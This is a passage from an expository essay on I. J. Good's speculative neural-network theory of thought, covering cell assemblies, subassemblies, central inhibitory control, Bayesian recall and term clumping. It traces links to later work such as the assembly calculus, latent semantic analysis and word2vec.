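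The next assembly depends on what the senses are picking up, the assembly that is active now, and the subassemblies still active from earlier assemblies. If someone hears "bank" a few seconds after "fisherman", the traces of "fisherman" might favour the river meaning over the money one. A sentence lasting ten seconds would take about twenty assemblies, so traces of its first words could still be active at the end. A well-formed assembly needs only a small fraction of its subassemblies to activate it. Good thought this was why practised readers don't have to look at all the print.

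Connections in a large network will be denser in some places than in others, and Good expected the denser patches to stay active longer. One could object that these patches should also become exhausted sooner, but he answered that their synapses will tend to be stronger. That answer is plausible but not conclusive, because nobody had measured which effect was larger. He also compared an assembly to the gel that forms when small molecules link into one enormous molecule. Other fairly large molecules can exist alongside the gel, as subassemblies can exist alongside the dominant assembly.

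In Milner's priming, an impulse too weak to fire a neuron makes the neuron easier to fire for a while. Priming serves some of the same functions as subassemblies, and Good admitted that it might be enough to explain the brain without them. He preferred subassemblies partly because they are distinct units, which suited his account of how the brain cleans up noisy signals.

### Regeneration

Good called this cleaning up "regeneration", a term from communications engineering for replacing a noisy signal with the clean one it most probably came from. Suppose the pulses sent to a relay station are either 0 or 5 volts, and one arrives at 4.2. The station can send on a clean 5, so the noise doesn't build up from one station to the next. This works only if the possible signals are far enough apart that noise doesn't make one look like another.

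Good thought that listeners do something similar with speech. No two people pronounce a word the same way, but the listener replaces each sound with the word and usually forgets the sound itself, which leaves less to remember and process.

Making a definite choice saves work but loses information. If the relay receives 2.6 volts and sends on a clean 5, its output doesn't show that the choice was almost a toss-up. Good's alternative was probabilistic regeneration, in which the receiver passes on the probability of each possible source, say 55% for 5 volts and 45% for 0. This takes more work than a definite choice but less than keeping the whole noisy signal. He thought a machine would need this method to understand ordinary speech, because definite decisions about every sound, word and sentence would together lose too much information unless people spoke with "priggish accuracy".

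In the brain, an assembly's firing is itself a regeneration. A mumbled word activates some of the neurons that a clear one would, and their connections activate most of the others. Good insisted that the result is only approximately the same each time. If an assembly always returned in exactly the same form, new occasions wouldn't change it and the network couldn't learn. He also suggested that an assembly's level of activity might often represent a probability. A doubtful word would then produce a weaker assembly and weaker subassemblies, so the doubt would still affect what came next.

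Good used the same picture to answer an objection Allport had made to Hebb's theory. Allport saw nothing in the theory to prevent a person from perceiving a whole and its parts equally vividly at the same time, which people don't seem to do. They can see a face, or attend to the eyes and nose separately. The assembly for the whole, Good argued, contains only some of the neurons from each part's assembly, along with others that belong to none of them, so perceiving the whole doesn't fully activate the assemblies for the parts.

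### How large is an assembly?

Good estimated an assembly's size using superimposed coding, an indexing method he had discussed in his IBM lecture. Each document has a card with N locations where a librarian can punch a hole. Each index term has v of these locations, chosen at random, and the librarian punches the locations of every term that applies to the document. To find the documents for a term, the librarian pulls every card with holes in all v of that term's locations. Some cards will match by accident because the holes for other terms cover the same locations, but this is rare if N is large and v is well chosen.

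A given term leaves any particular location unpunched with probability 1 − v/N. If m terms apply to the document, all of them leave it unpunched with probability (1 − v/N)^m. Good wanted this to equal one half, because cards with half their locations punched allow the greatest variety of patterns. With ten locations, for example, there are 252 ways to punch five holes but only 45 ways to punch two. So

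(1 − v/N)^m = 1/2

v/N = 1 − 2^(−1/m)

For m = 20, the fraction is 0.034, or about one thirtieth. A card with 300 locations and 20 terms should therefore have about ten holes per term. The chance that a half-punched card matches an unrelated term is then about (1/2)^10, or one in a thousand.

Applied to the brain, this gives each word an assembly of about a thirtieth of the cortex, or nearly 170 million of its five billion neurons. Two unrelated assemblies would share about 1/30 × 1/30 of the cortex by chance, or more than five million neurons.

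The figure of 20 comes from the parlour game Twenty Questions. Good reasoned that the game is fairly even, so about twenty clues must be enough to identify something. An assembly would take up a fifteenth of the cortex with ten clues and about one fifty-eighth with forty. He conceded that his estimate was "not much better than a guess" and that a brain, unlike a card, changes constantly.

The reason for aiming at one half also doesn't carry over very well from cards to neurons, a problem Good didn't mention. Half the card has holes only when all twenty terms are on it, but in his theory of the brain, one assembly is fully active at a time and only fragments of earlier ones remain. In an example later in the same section, he supposes that a total of one fifteenth of the cortex is active.

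The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and others had found that electrically stimulating a small area of the cortex could stop a patient from recalling part of their vocabulary. This might suggest that the brain stores those words in one place, contrary to Good's theory. Good answered that a large, spread-out network might have special points where stimulation can inhibit the whole network. That is possible, but it means such experiments can't easily distinguish his theory from one in which each word has its own small location.

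### Reciting pi

Good's most detailed example of subassemblies is a person reciting pi. The mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer could each recite several hundred digits. Suppose the reciter has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The current digit isn't enough to determine the next one. In 3.14159265358, the first 5 is followed by a 9, the second by a 3, and the third by an 8.

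Six digits are enough to determine the next one if no run of six occurs twice in the first 500. For example, 5 follows 415926. Six is a sensible length because 500 random digits would contain about one repeated run of five on average, but would have only about a one-in-nine chance of containing a repeated run of six.

The network therefore has to keep track of the last six digits and their order. Good supposed that each digit's assembly has several subassemblies with different lifetimes. If at least one of them dies out at each step, those that remain indicate how long ago the digit came up. For illustration, say that each digit starts with six active subassemblies and loses one per step. Just after the 6 in 415926, the position would be:

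| Digit | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subassemblies still active | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

This combination activates the assembly for 5. A different order of the same digits would leave a different combination.

Good didn't discuss a complication that arises at the next step. When the 5 fires again, all six of its subassemblies become active, which erases the evidence that there was also a 5 four steps earlier. About 85% of random six-digit runs contain a repeated digit, so the traces would often be less informative than the digits. The reciter could avoid this with traces that last for more than six steps. Good thought there was a strong possibility that a calculating prodigy has a separate assembly for each of the hundred pairs of digits, in which case repeats would be much rarer.

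If someone recites the digits more slowly, the traces have more time to fade between digits, and at some pace too few will remain to determine the next digit. Good pointed out that finding this pace by experiment would give quantitative information about how many subassemblies there are and how long they last.

### The central control

In Milner's repair of Hebb's theory, active neurons inhibit their neighbours. Good pictured the resulting assembly as a three-dimensional fishing net that fills the cortex, with inhibited neurons in the holes. He worried that one brain might not have room for enough different nets.

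He found an alternative in Penfield's theory that a region beneath the cortex, the centrencephalic system, coordinates it. *Penfield's Prediction* quotes Penfield's definition of the system as circuits that "must unite the two hemispheres" within the diencephalon, which lies beneath the cortex. Some people thought that Penfield's theory contradicted Hebb's, but Good thought that it made Hebb's easier to accept, because the central region could regulate the total amount of activity.

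When activity in the cortex rises, the central control sends more inhibitory pulses to the inactive parts, so the active assembly can't spread to the whole cortex. When activity falls, the control stimulates it. The subassemblies left over from earlier thoughts then become more active, until they reach a critical level and the neurons outside them are mostly inhibited. Good defines this as the moment an assembly begins to fire. If this combination of subassemblies has never fired before, the connections between them strengthen and they form a new assembly. Good thought a new assembly formed whenever someone learns something or thinks of a new concept.

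The control limits how many neurons are active but not how they are arranged, so it allows far more patterns than local inhibition does. In a row of twelve neurons with four active, there are 495 possible patterns if any four can be active together. If each active neuron silences the neurons next to it, there are only 126, and if it silences two on each side, there are 15.

A possible pattern is an assembly only if its neurons also have strong connections with one another, so Good still wanted theorems on how many assemblies a network can hold. He suspected that the answer depends on the thinness of the cortex, which would measure about 50 centimetres by 50 centimetres by 2 millimetres if flattened. He argued that thin cortices must have some advantage, or people would have thicker ones.

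Good called his version "assembly theory, MARK III", after the "Mark II" in the title of Milner's paper. He proposed giving the artificial network the shape of an umbrella, with the spikes filling a cone. He liked that one mechanism could explain both the steadiness of the cortex and degrees of wakefulness, and he hoped it could explain brain waves too. If the control raises and lowers activity every half second or so when little else is happening, the result should look like the slow delta rhythm of sleep.

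Good didn't explain how a central region could inhibit only the inactive neurons, which seems to require information about every part of the cortex. It would be simpler to inhibit all neurons equally and rely on the active neurons' strong connections to keep them firing.

### How much inhibition would the network need?

Good ended his account of the mechanism with a small calculation to show how a quantitative theory might develop. He assumed that every pair of neurons is equally likely to be connected, that each neuron receives m inhibitory synapses, and that a single active inhibitory synapse outweighs any number of excitatory ones. Let b be the proportion of the cortex that is active, including both the dominant assembly and the leftover subassemblies.

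A neuron escapes inhibition only if all m of the neurons that could inhibit it are quiet. Each is quiet with probability 1 − b, so the neuron escapes with probability (1 − b)^m. To be active, it must also escape inhibition by the central control. The active proportion must therefore be smaller than the proportion that escapes:

b < (1 − b)^m

m < log b / log(1 − b)

In the web transcription of the essay, m must be less than 52 if b is 1/15, but the formula gives a limit of about 39. With 52 inhibitory synapses each, only 2.8% of neurons would escape inhibition, too few to keep 6.7% of the cortex active. The limit would be 52 if b were about 1/18.4, so either number could be wrong, and the error could be Good's or the transcriber's.

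The error does not undermine Good's use of the result. He noticed that the cortex has about 2^32 neurons, the number that 32 doublings of a single cell would produce. He suggested that each neuron might acquire one inhibitory synapse per generation as the brain grows, for a total of 31, which is below both limits. With 31, about 12% of neurons would escape local inhibition, and the central control would have to silence a little over two fifths of those to leave one fifteenth of all neurons active. Close neurons would also tend to inhibit each other more than distant ones, as Milner had required.

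Good described his assumptions as "provisional and artificial" and the example as much more speculative than the subassembly theory. The calculation is most useful as a warning to designers that, under these assumptions, a few dozen too many inhibitory synapses on each neuron would make the intended level of activity impossible, however many thousands of excitatory synapses it had. He doubted that any biochemical process could get the number of inhibitory synapses right without feedback while the brain matured.

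### Five levels of memory

Good supposed that human memory, like computer storage, has several levels. He called his classification conjectural.

| Level | Duration | What holds the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | About half a second | The active assembly |
| Attention span | Half a second to 10 seconds, perhaps several minutes | Active subassemblies |
| Short-term | From 10 seconds or 10 minutes to about a day | Primed neurons |
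| Medium-term | From about a day to a month under the age of 30, or a week over the age of 50 | The strengths of synapses |
| Long-term | From about a month to a hundred years | The strengths of synapses, with more loss of detail |

Priming looks like the weakest part of the proposal. Good reported that Milner assumed its effect dies away after a few seconds, but the third level requires some of it to last for up to a day. Good suggested that the time could vary greatly from neuron to neuron, but a day is well over ten thousand times as long as a few seconds, and he offered no measurements to support such a range.

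He considered the second level essential for a machine. He thought intelligence requires an attention span about twenty times as long as a single assembly lasts, or about ten seconds in a person. A machine's assemblies needn't last about half a second, as a person's do, and its span might usefully cover somewhat more than twenty of them. He expected diminishing returns from longer sequences, because they would leave less of the network for each assembly, and because sufficiently complex concepts would have more relationships with one another than the network could handle.

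### What became of Penfield's theory?

Penfield wanted his system to explain much more than the level of activity in the cortex. According to *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia*, he proposed that a two-way pathway between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, brings together consciousness, memory, speech and deliberate action.

Researchers still disagree about how the brainstem and cortex contribute to consciousness. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* defends Penfield's view that the conscious state originates in the upper brainstem, based partly on his finding that patients stayed conscious after surgeons removed large areas of cortex but lost consciousness when the upper brainstem was damaged. *A little history goes a long way* emphasises that he also stimulated the cortex of awake patients and asked them what they experienced, which provided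 compelling evidence that the cortex plays a role in conscious experience.

Good's design needs only a central region that can adjust activity across the cortex, so it doesn't require an answer to that question. There is better evidence for such a region. Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper attributed absence seizures, brief lapses of consciousness, to disturbances in the centrencephalic system. *Alpha2-Adrenergic Receptors as a Pharmacological Target for Spike-Wave Epilepsy* describes two later theories of these seizures, from 1968 and 1991, that also give the thalamus a key role. When experimenters stimulated particular parts of the thalamus in cats three times a second, the cats developed the widespread electrical discharges typical of such seizures and behaved as if they were having one.

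One part of the thalamus, the centromedian nucleus, resembles Good's regulator fairly closely. It connects to much of the cortex and is central to cortical excitability and wakefulness, according to *Expanding Brain–Computer Interfaces for Controlling Epilepsy Networks*. Doctors have tried to treat epilepsy by stimulating this nucleus. In a controlled trial with six patients, seizures fell by 30% during stimulation and by 8% during sham treatment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in so small a group.

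Some seizures produce a crude version of the pattern Good described, with high activity in one place and inhibition elsewhere. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* reports that when intense activity in the temporal lobe reaches regions near the brain's midline, activity in the frontal and parietal cortex tends to fall. This is a correlation seen in malfunctioning brains, so it doesn't establish that a healthy brain uses the same mechanism to keep one thought from spreading over the whole cortex.

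### Assemblies in the brain

Hebb's central idea has lasted better than Penfield's, but it remains hard to test. *The Minimal k-Core Problem for Modeling k-Assemblies* finds too little evidence to contradict Hebb's definition of an assembly. Statistical methods can pick out members of an active assembly, because these neurons fire together more often than chance would predict, but nobody can yet identify all the assemblies in a brain. A thirtieth of the human cortex would be especially hard to observe, since no instrument can follow 170 million neurons individually.

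Li, Liu and Tsien (2016) wrote in *Theory of Connectivity* that the cell assembly was still "ill-defined", and listed its size among the open questions. They also rejected the common assumption that an assembly starts out as a randomly connected group. In their theory, the brain consists of assemblies whose basic wiring is laid down during development. If they are right, Good overestimated how much the brain relies on chance.

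Researchers also disagree about how widely an assembly extends. *Thinking in circuits* notes that some proposals confine it to a small piece of brain, while others spread it over distant regions, including regions outside the cortex. Good is firmly in the second group. The choice affects the machine's design, because a network of small local assemblies would need fewer long-distance connections and could hold several thoughts in different places.

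Tetzlaff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Hebbian Cell Assemblies for Nonlinear Computation*, simulated a network with several assemblies active at the same time. They combined ordinary strengthening of synapses with a slower process called synaptic scaling, which together formed assemblies and kept their activity from interfering. The network learned to control a robot in a manipulation task that had six degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement or rotation) and required assemblies to cooperate. A simulation can't establish how many assemblies a brain uses at once, but this one suggests that an artificial network can keep its assemblies distinct without letting one dominate, contrary to Good's assumption.

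### The assembly calculus

The kind of mathematics Good wanted has also begun to appear. In 2020 Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the assembly calculus, a model in which the basic unit of computation is an assembly of neurons. As *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* (2021) explains, the model divides the brain into areas of n neurons each, connects the neurons within each area at random, and advances time in steps.

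*A Biologically Plausible Parser* (2021) describes a model that adds up the weighted inputs to every neuron at each step. Only the k neurons with the largest totals fire, where k is much smaller than the number of neurons, n. This rule, called the "cap", represents inhibition. If six neurons have total inputs of 5, 9, 2, 7, 4 and 8, and k is 3, the neurons with 9, 8 and 7 fire. Doubling every input does not change which neurons fire, because the same three still have the largest totals.

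Like Good's central control, the cap fixes how many neurons can be active but not which ones. It is much simpler, since it goes straight to the right number without any rise and fall. It also applies to each area separately, so different areas can have active assemblies at the same time.

An assembly forms when one group of neurons repeatedly stimulates another area. At first the winners are the neurons that happen to receive the most connections from the group. Hebb's rule strengthens those connections and the ones among the winners, so the same neurons tend to win again. *Effects of Plasticity Functions on Neural Assemblies* (2021) describes how the winners are expected to eventually stay the same from one step to the next. The area then has a stable assembly for the stimulus.

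Other operations link two assemblies, merge them, or complete an assembly from part of it. The last of these is close to what Good meant by regeneration. Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that the operations succeed for nearly all random wirings of the model. This supports Good's hope that a designer could leave much of the wiring to chance, as long as the network has a learning rule and a limit on its activity.

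Later researchers used the calculus to analyse sentences. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026), which applies it to speech, describes a parser that has separate areas for grammatical roles. The word "man" activates an assembly in the subject area, and "saw" activates one in the verb area that becomes linked to the subject. The program recovers the sentence's structure by following these links. However, its designers supplied the assemblies for the words in advance, so the parser doesn't show a network learning language from experience, as Good's machine was supposed to do.

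Good had asked for a theorem on how many distinct assemblies can exist in one network. *The Minimal k-Core Problem for Modeling k-Assemblies* attributes the same question to the brain theorist Günther Palm, who made it the main problem of cell assembly theory. A proof that the calculus's operations work doesn't give that number. The calculus, as these papers describe it, also has no equivalent of subassemblies that fade at different rates, so it would need another way to keep the last six digits of pi in order.

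## How would one thought call up the next?

In Good's theory, the next thought depends on traces of earlier ones. To work out which thought should follow from those traces, he compared the brain to a library. Remembering a name from a few clues is like finding a document from a few index terms, and he treated both as problems in probability.

### Recall as a library search

A punched-card search finds only the documents that match every index term. A statistical system gives each term a weight, so a document missing one term can still rank near the top.

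Good imagined giving every document its own circuit of filters. A customer's terms would go out to all the documents at once, as when someone asks a theatre audience whether there is a doctor in the house. A central control would pick the document whose circuit responded most strongly. If the customer wasn't satisfied, the control would disconnect that circuit and try again. Ideally the system would also give probabilities. It might stop after ten documents, or once the documents found had a combined probability above 95%.

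Good thought it "virtually certain" that the brain also searches in parallel, mainly because nerve signals are too slow for checking items one at a time. At a thousand pulses a second, a brain that checked one item per pulse would take 30 seconds to search a vocabulary of 30,000 words and almost three hours to search ten million statements.

He also saw evidence for parallel search in word frequencies. The rth most common word in a language occurs roughly 1/r times as often as the most common, a pattern called Zipf's law. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had explained this by assuming that the effort of finding a word in memory is proportional to log r. On that assumption, the 10,000th most common word takes four times as much effort to find as the 10th. If people searched a list one word at a time, starting with the most common, the 10,000th would take a thousand times as much effort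 as the 10th. Good thought the logarithmic growth suited a parallel search. This is weaker evidence, because it depends on Mandelbrot's explanation being right. A serial search could also take about log r steps if it used a branching index with the common words near the top.

Good allowed that the search might be partly serial, since less familiar memories take longer to recall. Perhaps they need more clues before they respond strongly enough. A wrong answer can block the right one for several seconds, or longer if the person panics, because it brings its own clues to mind. Someone who has struggled for a name is often certain of it once it comes, because the name brings up clues that the person could have used but hadn't thought of.

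### Adding up the clues

Good's basic quantity is mutual information, the logarithm of the factor by which one event changes the probability of another. If D is the item someone is looking for and W is a clue,

I(D : W) = log [P(D and W) / (P(D) × P(W))]

Information theorists often use the term for an average over all possible events, but Good used it for single events. Suppose that clues W₁ to Wₘ are independent of one another, both in general and when D is the right item. Then

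log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, written with logarithms so that the clues' contributions can be added.

Suppose a woman is trying to remember which of her 1,024 acquaintances lent her a book. At first they all seem equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/1,024, which is −10 as a base-2 logarithm. She then remembers that the lender plays chess and is a mathematician. Of her acquaintances, 64 play chess and 128 are mathematicians. The first clue makes each chess player 16 times as likely, which adds 4, and the second makes each mathematician 8 times as likely, which adds 3. An acquaintance who fits both clues ends up at −3, a probability of one in eight. This is correct if exactly eight acquaintances fit both.

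But mathematicians may be unusually fond of chess. If 32 acquaintances fit both clues, the true probability is 1/32, which has a base-2 logarithm of −5. The simple sum is then too high by 2 because the clues partly repeat each other. If only two acquaintances fit both, the true probability is 1/2, which has a logarithm of −1, and the sum is too low by 2.

Good therefore added correction terms, which he called interactions:

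log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + Σ I(D, Wᵣ) − Σ I(D, Wᵣ, Wₛ) + Σ I(D, Wᵣ, Wₛ, Wₜ) − …

The second sum covers every pair of clues, the third covers every set of three, and so on. The interaction of an item with two clues is

I(D, W₁, W₂) = I(D : W₁) + I(D : W₂) − I(D : W₁ and W₂)

This is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 when 32 acquaintances fit both clues, and 4 + 3 − 9 = −2 when two do.

Without interactions between clues, the formula is a weighted sum of the kind a simple perceptron computes. Good compared the interactions between pairs of clues to the advantage of having two bishops in chess. Two bishops are worth more than twice as much as one, so a program that only adds up the values of separate pieces undervalues the pair.

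### Combinations that never occur

There are far too many interactions to measure. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion sets of three. Good put the upper limit at ten million statements in a lifetime. If each statement had ten different words, it would contain 45 pairs, for a total of 450 million. That would be just enough for every possible pair to come up once if none repeated. Since common pairs repeat often, most pairs would never come up. The same statements would contain only 1.2 billion sets of three words, or about one for every 3,750 possible sets.

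A library could collect data by recording which index terms a customer used and which document satisfied the customer. Good called it very misleading to record a "no" for every term the customer left out, because leaving out a term is different from saying that it doesn't apply. A table covering every combination of yes-or-no answers for 30,000 terms would also need 2^30,000 entries per document, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

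Some interactions therefore have to be left out. Good justified this by the principle of maximum entropy, which he summarised as assuming as much statistical independence as one can. He had proved that if the frequency of every combination of up to r items is known, the principle sets all interactions among more than r items to zero. However, the theorem uses a slightly different measure of interaction from his recall formula, and he left open whether a similar result holds for the formula's measure.

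### Storing the interactions in the network

Good thought the brain might store these quantities in the subassemblies that assemblies share. If the assemblies for "bus" and "fare" overlap, then thinking of a bus also activates part of the assembly for "fare". An item's prior log-probability might be the strength of its connection to the central control.

If assemblies B and C have just fired, the force they exert on a third assembly, A, is

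|A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|

Here A.B is the set of subassemblies that A and B share, and the bars stand for the total current strength of a set. The last term is subtracted because the first two both count the subassemblies common to all three assemblies. For example, if the three terms are 40, 30 and 10, the force on A is 40 + 30 − 10 = 60. As in the recall formula, the pairwise terms are added and the three-way term is subtracted.

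An overlap weakens as subassemblies die out, so recent thoughts have more influence. Good inferred that someone trying to remember something should hold all the best clues in mind and not let weaker ones come in between.

This correspondence doesn't cover clues that mean more together than they do apart, a gap Good didn't discuss. An overlap can't have a negative strength, so the correction can only make the total smaller. That works for clues that partly repeat each other, such as playing chess and being a mathematician. But "hot" and "dog" barely suggest a sausage separately, while together they do. The network could have a separate assembly for the phrase, as Good supposed it would for familiar phrases, but that only helps with combinations the network has already processed.

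Unrelated assemblies also share some neurons by chance. When two of them fire in succession, the connections among the shared neurons get slightly stronger, and new subassemblies can form among those neurons. In a longer sequence, the links between neighbouring thoughts tend to be strongest. Each assembly fired because of the traces of the ones before it, so similar traces will tend to set it off again when someone recalls the sequence. Good concluded that people would have little tendency to remember events in reverse order.

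The chance overlaps shrink very quickly as the number of assemblies, q, increases. If each assembly takes up a thirtieth of the cortex (Good's rough guess), q unrelated assemblies have about (1/30)^q of it in common. In a cortex of five billion neurons, this comes to:

| Assemblies (q) | Neurons in common (about) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 185,000 |
| 4 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 206 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.2 |

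The expected overlap falls to a single neuron when

q = log(5,000,000,000) / log 30 ≈ 6.6

so q can't be more than about six. The practical limit is probably lower, because seven neurons are hardly enough to keep activity circulating, and losing one or two of them could destroy the memory. The limit also depends on the guess of one thirtieth. It would be eight if an assembly took up a fifteenth of the cortex, and five if it took up one fifty-eighth. Assemblies that already have an association can share more neurons than this.

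Good didn't think the limit was a serious disadvantage, since statisticians usually ignore interactions among many factors. He also cited an experiment on immediate recall, in which people could repeat up to fifty words of nonsense about as well as meaningful text if each word was likely to follow the previous five. Sequences of six words were apparently enough, which agrees with his limit, but he had little reason to expect the agreement because he thought immediate recall worked very differently from long-term recall.

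### Measuring causes instead

To use mutual information, the brain would have to add a constant to log P(A) before a connection's strength could represent it, because the logarithm of a probability is negative. Good thought this would make the calculation "ill-conditioned", meaning that small errors in the strengths could lead to large errors in the result.

The alternative he slightly preferred came from his work on causation. If E is the firing of an assembly and F is an earlier thought, then the tendency of F to cause E is

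K(E : F) = log [P(not E) / P(not E | F)]

This measures how much F reduces the chance that E *doesn't* happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assembly has a 20% chance of firing and that either of two earlier thoughts would raise this to 60%. Each thought halves the chance that the assembly doesn't fire, from 80% to 40%, so each has a K of 1 in base-2 logarithms. If the thoughts are independent causes, together they halve that chance twice, to 20%, so the assembly has an 80% chance of firing.

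Adding up mutual information would give an impossible probability here. Each thought triples the chance of firing, so two would multiply it by nine, to 180%. Adding assumes a kind of independence that these probabilities rule out. Good didn't give this as a reason for preferring K, but it seems a sound one.

He explained independent causes with a firing squad of two marksmen. Once the sergeant has given the order, whether one hits doesn't depend on whether the other does. The prisoner survives only if both miss, so the chances of surviving each shot multiply and their logarithms add.

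The assembly with the largest K isn't always the one most likely to fire, because it may have been very unlikely to begin with. To correct for this, Good proposed that the central control add a force of −log[1 − P(E)] to each assembly, where P(E) is the assembly's prior probability. With natural logarithms, this force is almost equal to P(E) when P(E) is small, so an assembly with a prior probability of 1% needs an added force of about 0.01. If no assembly's total force reaches a threshold, a new assembly forms or the next thought is "very much of a non sequitur".

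### "Ferry" and "fare"

Neither measure of association helps with two words that have never occurred together. Good's example was "ferry" and "fare". Someone who has never met this pair can still see that the words belong together, as "bus" and "fare" do. A machine that relied only on frequencies would miss this, and Good gave A. M. Uttley's conditional probability machines as an example. Calculating mutual information directly from the counts doesn't work either, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

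Good suggested looking for clumps, groups of items that tend to occur with the same other items. He called the search for them "botryology", apparently after the Greek word for a bunch of grapes. His method starts with a table that has a row for each index term, a column for each document, and the frequency of the term in the document as the entry. It then goes as follows:

1. Add a small constant, less than 1, to every frequency so that there are no zeros, and take logarithms.
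2. Balance the table by adding one number to each row and another to each column, chosen so that every row and every column adds up to zero. A positive entry then means, roughly, that the term is more common in that document than one would expect from how common the term is and how long the document is.
3. Mark each term +1 or −1, perhaps at random. Score each document by adding its entries for the +1 terms and subtracting those for the −1 terms, and mark the document +1 or −1 according to the sign of its score.
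4. Score the terms in the same way from the documents' marks, and keep going back and forth until the overall score stops changing.

The terms marked +1 are one clump and those marked −1 are another, and each has a matching clump of documents.

Suppose four invented documents have the index terms "fare" and "bus", "bus" and "ferry", "ferry" and "passenger", and "passenger" and "fare". Four more documents use four musical terms in the same pattern. "Ferry" and "fare" never occur in the same document. After balancing and a change of scale, the entry for a term and a document is 3 if the document has the term and −1 if it doesn't.

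Start by marking only "fare" and "bus" as +1. The three documents containing either word get positive scores, and the other five get negative ones. When these documents are used to score the terms, "ferry" gets

3 − 3 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 2

The 3 comes from the document "ferry" shares with "bus", and the −3 from the one it shares with "passenger", which still has a negative mark. The next two numbers come from the other transport documents, and the 4 from its absence from all four music documents. "Ferry" and "passenger" therefore join the clump with "fare". In the next round the fourth transport document joins, and after that nothing changes.

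Repeating the process within each clump gives a tree of smaller and smaller clumps. Good often wanted clumps to overlap, which he could arrange by admitting terms with slightly negative scores. The clumps would help to estimate the association between "ferry" and "fare", which couldn't be estimated from the counts alone. He admitted that the statistical methods for this step weren't completely worked out. He thought the same clumping method could classify diseases, with symptoms in place of index terms and patients in place of documents.

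In the neural network, an active assembly would slightly activate others closely associated with it. If this kept happening among the members of a clump, a new assembly might form to represent the whole clump, perhaps with a word such as "vehicle" attached. The slight activity would be unconscious, so the new idea would seem to arrive as a flash of inspiration. Good called making this mechanism effective "one of the most vital problems" in designing the machine, and he didn't have a solution.

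### A list of numbers for every word

Good also proposed relating index terms to documents by describing each term and document with a vector, or list of numbers. If B is the balanced table and B′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, multiplying them in either order gives a square table. BB′ compares every pair of terms, and B′B compares every pair of documents.

An eigenvector of a square table is a pattern of numbers that is only scaled when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. In the invented example, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue gives one value to all the transport terms and the opposite value to all the musical ones. BB′ and B′B have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so Good could match each pattern of terms with a pattern of documents. A term's vector consists of its numbers in all the term patterns, and a document's vector of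 its numbers in the matching document patterns. He defined the relevance of a term to a document as the correlation between their vectors.

Good expected the amount of calculation to be "exceedingly great", whereas he thought the next generation of computers might be able to handle the clumping method.

### Latent semantic analysis

Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues published a similar method 25 years later in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990). They wanted to help people find documents that use different words from the ones they search for. They reported that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time.

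Their method also starts with a table of terms and documents. Singular value decomposition breaks the table into pairs of matching patterns, one of terms and one of documents, and gives each pair a strength. The researchers kept only the strongest 100 or so. A query's vector is based on the average of its terms' vectors, and the system returns the documents whose vectors point in the most similar directions. In a demonstration with nine titles, the query "human computer interaction" picked out all five titles on the subject, although two of them shared no index term with the query.

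The patterns in a singular value decomposition are the eigenvectors of the same two square tables Good used, as Deerwester and colleagues explained in a footnote. Good was therefore, in effect, proposing a singular value decomposition of his balanced table. He later published a paper on the technique, *Some Applications of the Singular Decomposition of a Matrix* (1969).

Latent semantic analysis, as Deerwester and colleagues first described it, differed in using the raw counts, without logarithms or balancing. More importantly, they discarded the weaker patterns. They thought the original table was unreliable because people's choice of words is partly random, so they didn't want to reproduce it exactly. In the invented example, a system that kept only the strongest pattern would treat "fare" as relevant to the document on ferries and passengers, even though the document doesn't contain the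 word.

Good proposed keeping all the patterns and gave them equal weight. This makes the vectors of any two different terms perpendicular, so "ferry" is no closer to "fare" than to "violin". He only needed to compare terms with documents, but his version couldn't have grouped related words as latent semantic analysis does. Matching the patterns by eigenvalue alone is also a technical flaw, because reversing every sign in an eigenvector gives another equally valid one. This leaves the sign of each match undecided, and a different choice would change the correlations. A singular value decomposition settles the signs because its patterns must add up to the original table.

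### Word vectors

The closest match to Good's use of mutual information came later still. Word2vec is a program that learns a vector for each word from a large amount of text. It keeps one set of vectors for words and another for the neighbouring words that form their contexts. For each real pair of a word and a neighbour, it makes k false pairs by choosing neighbours at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that the product of the two vectors is high for real pairs and low for false ones.

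Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is aiming for. If the vectors are long enough, the best possible product for a word w and a context c is

w · c = I(w : c) − log k

where I is Good's mutual information for single events. Suppose that a pair occurs 30 times in the text, ten times as often as chance would predict. With k = 5, the program would see about 15 false copies of the pair. Real copies outnumber false ones by two to one, and log 10 − log 5 = log 2. Word2vec never builds a table of mutual information, but its vectors are an attempt to factorise one, that is, to write it as the product of two smaller tables.

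Good's balanced table is similar to this one. Mutual information is the logarithm of a count, minus a number for the row and a number for the column, plus a constant. Balancing makes the same kind of subtractions, but it uses averages of logarithms where mutual information uses logarithms of totals. Levy and Goldberg also mentioned adding a small "fake" count to deal with pairs that never occur, much as Good did. Their columns were neighbouring words rather than documents, which Good used.

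Levy and Goldberg also tried factorising a simplified version of the table by singular value decomposition, with vectors of 1,000 numbers learned from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. This did slightly better than word2vec at matching people's judgements of which words are similar. On grammatical analogies, such as "good" is to "best" as "smart" is to "smartest", word2vec got 63% right and singular value decomposition got 45%. Singular value decomposition treats every entry in the table equally, as Good's eigenvector method would have, whereas word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this difference explained why word2vec did better on the analogies.

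### Did Good influence these methods?

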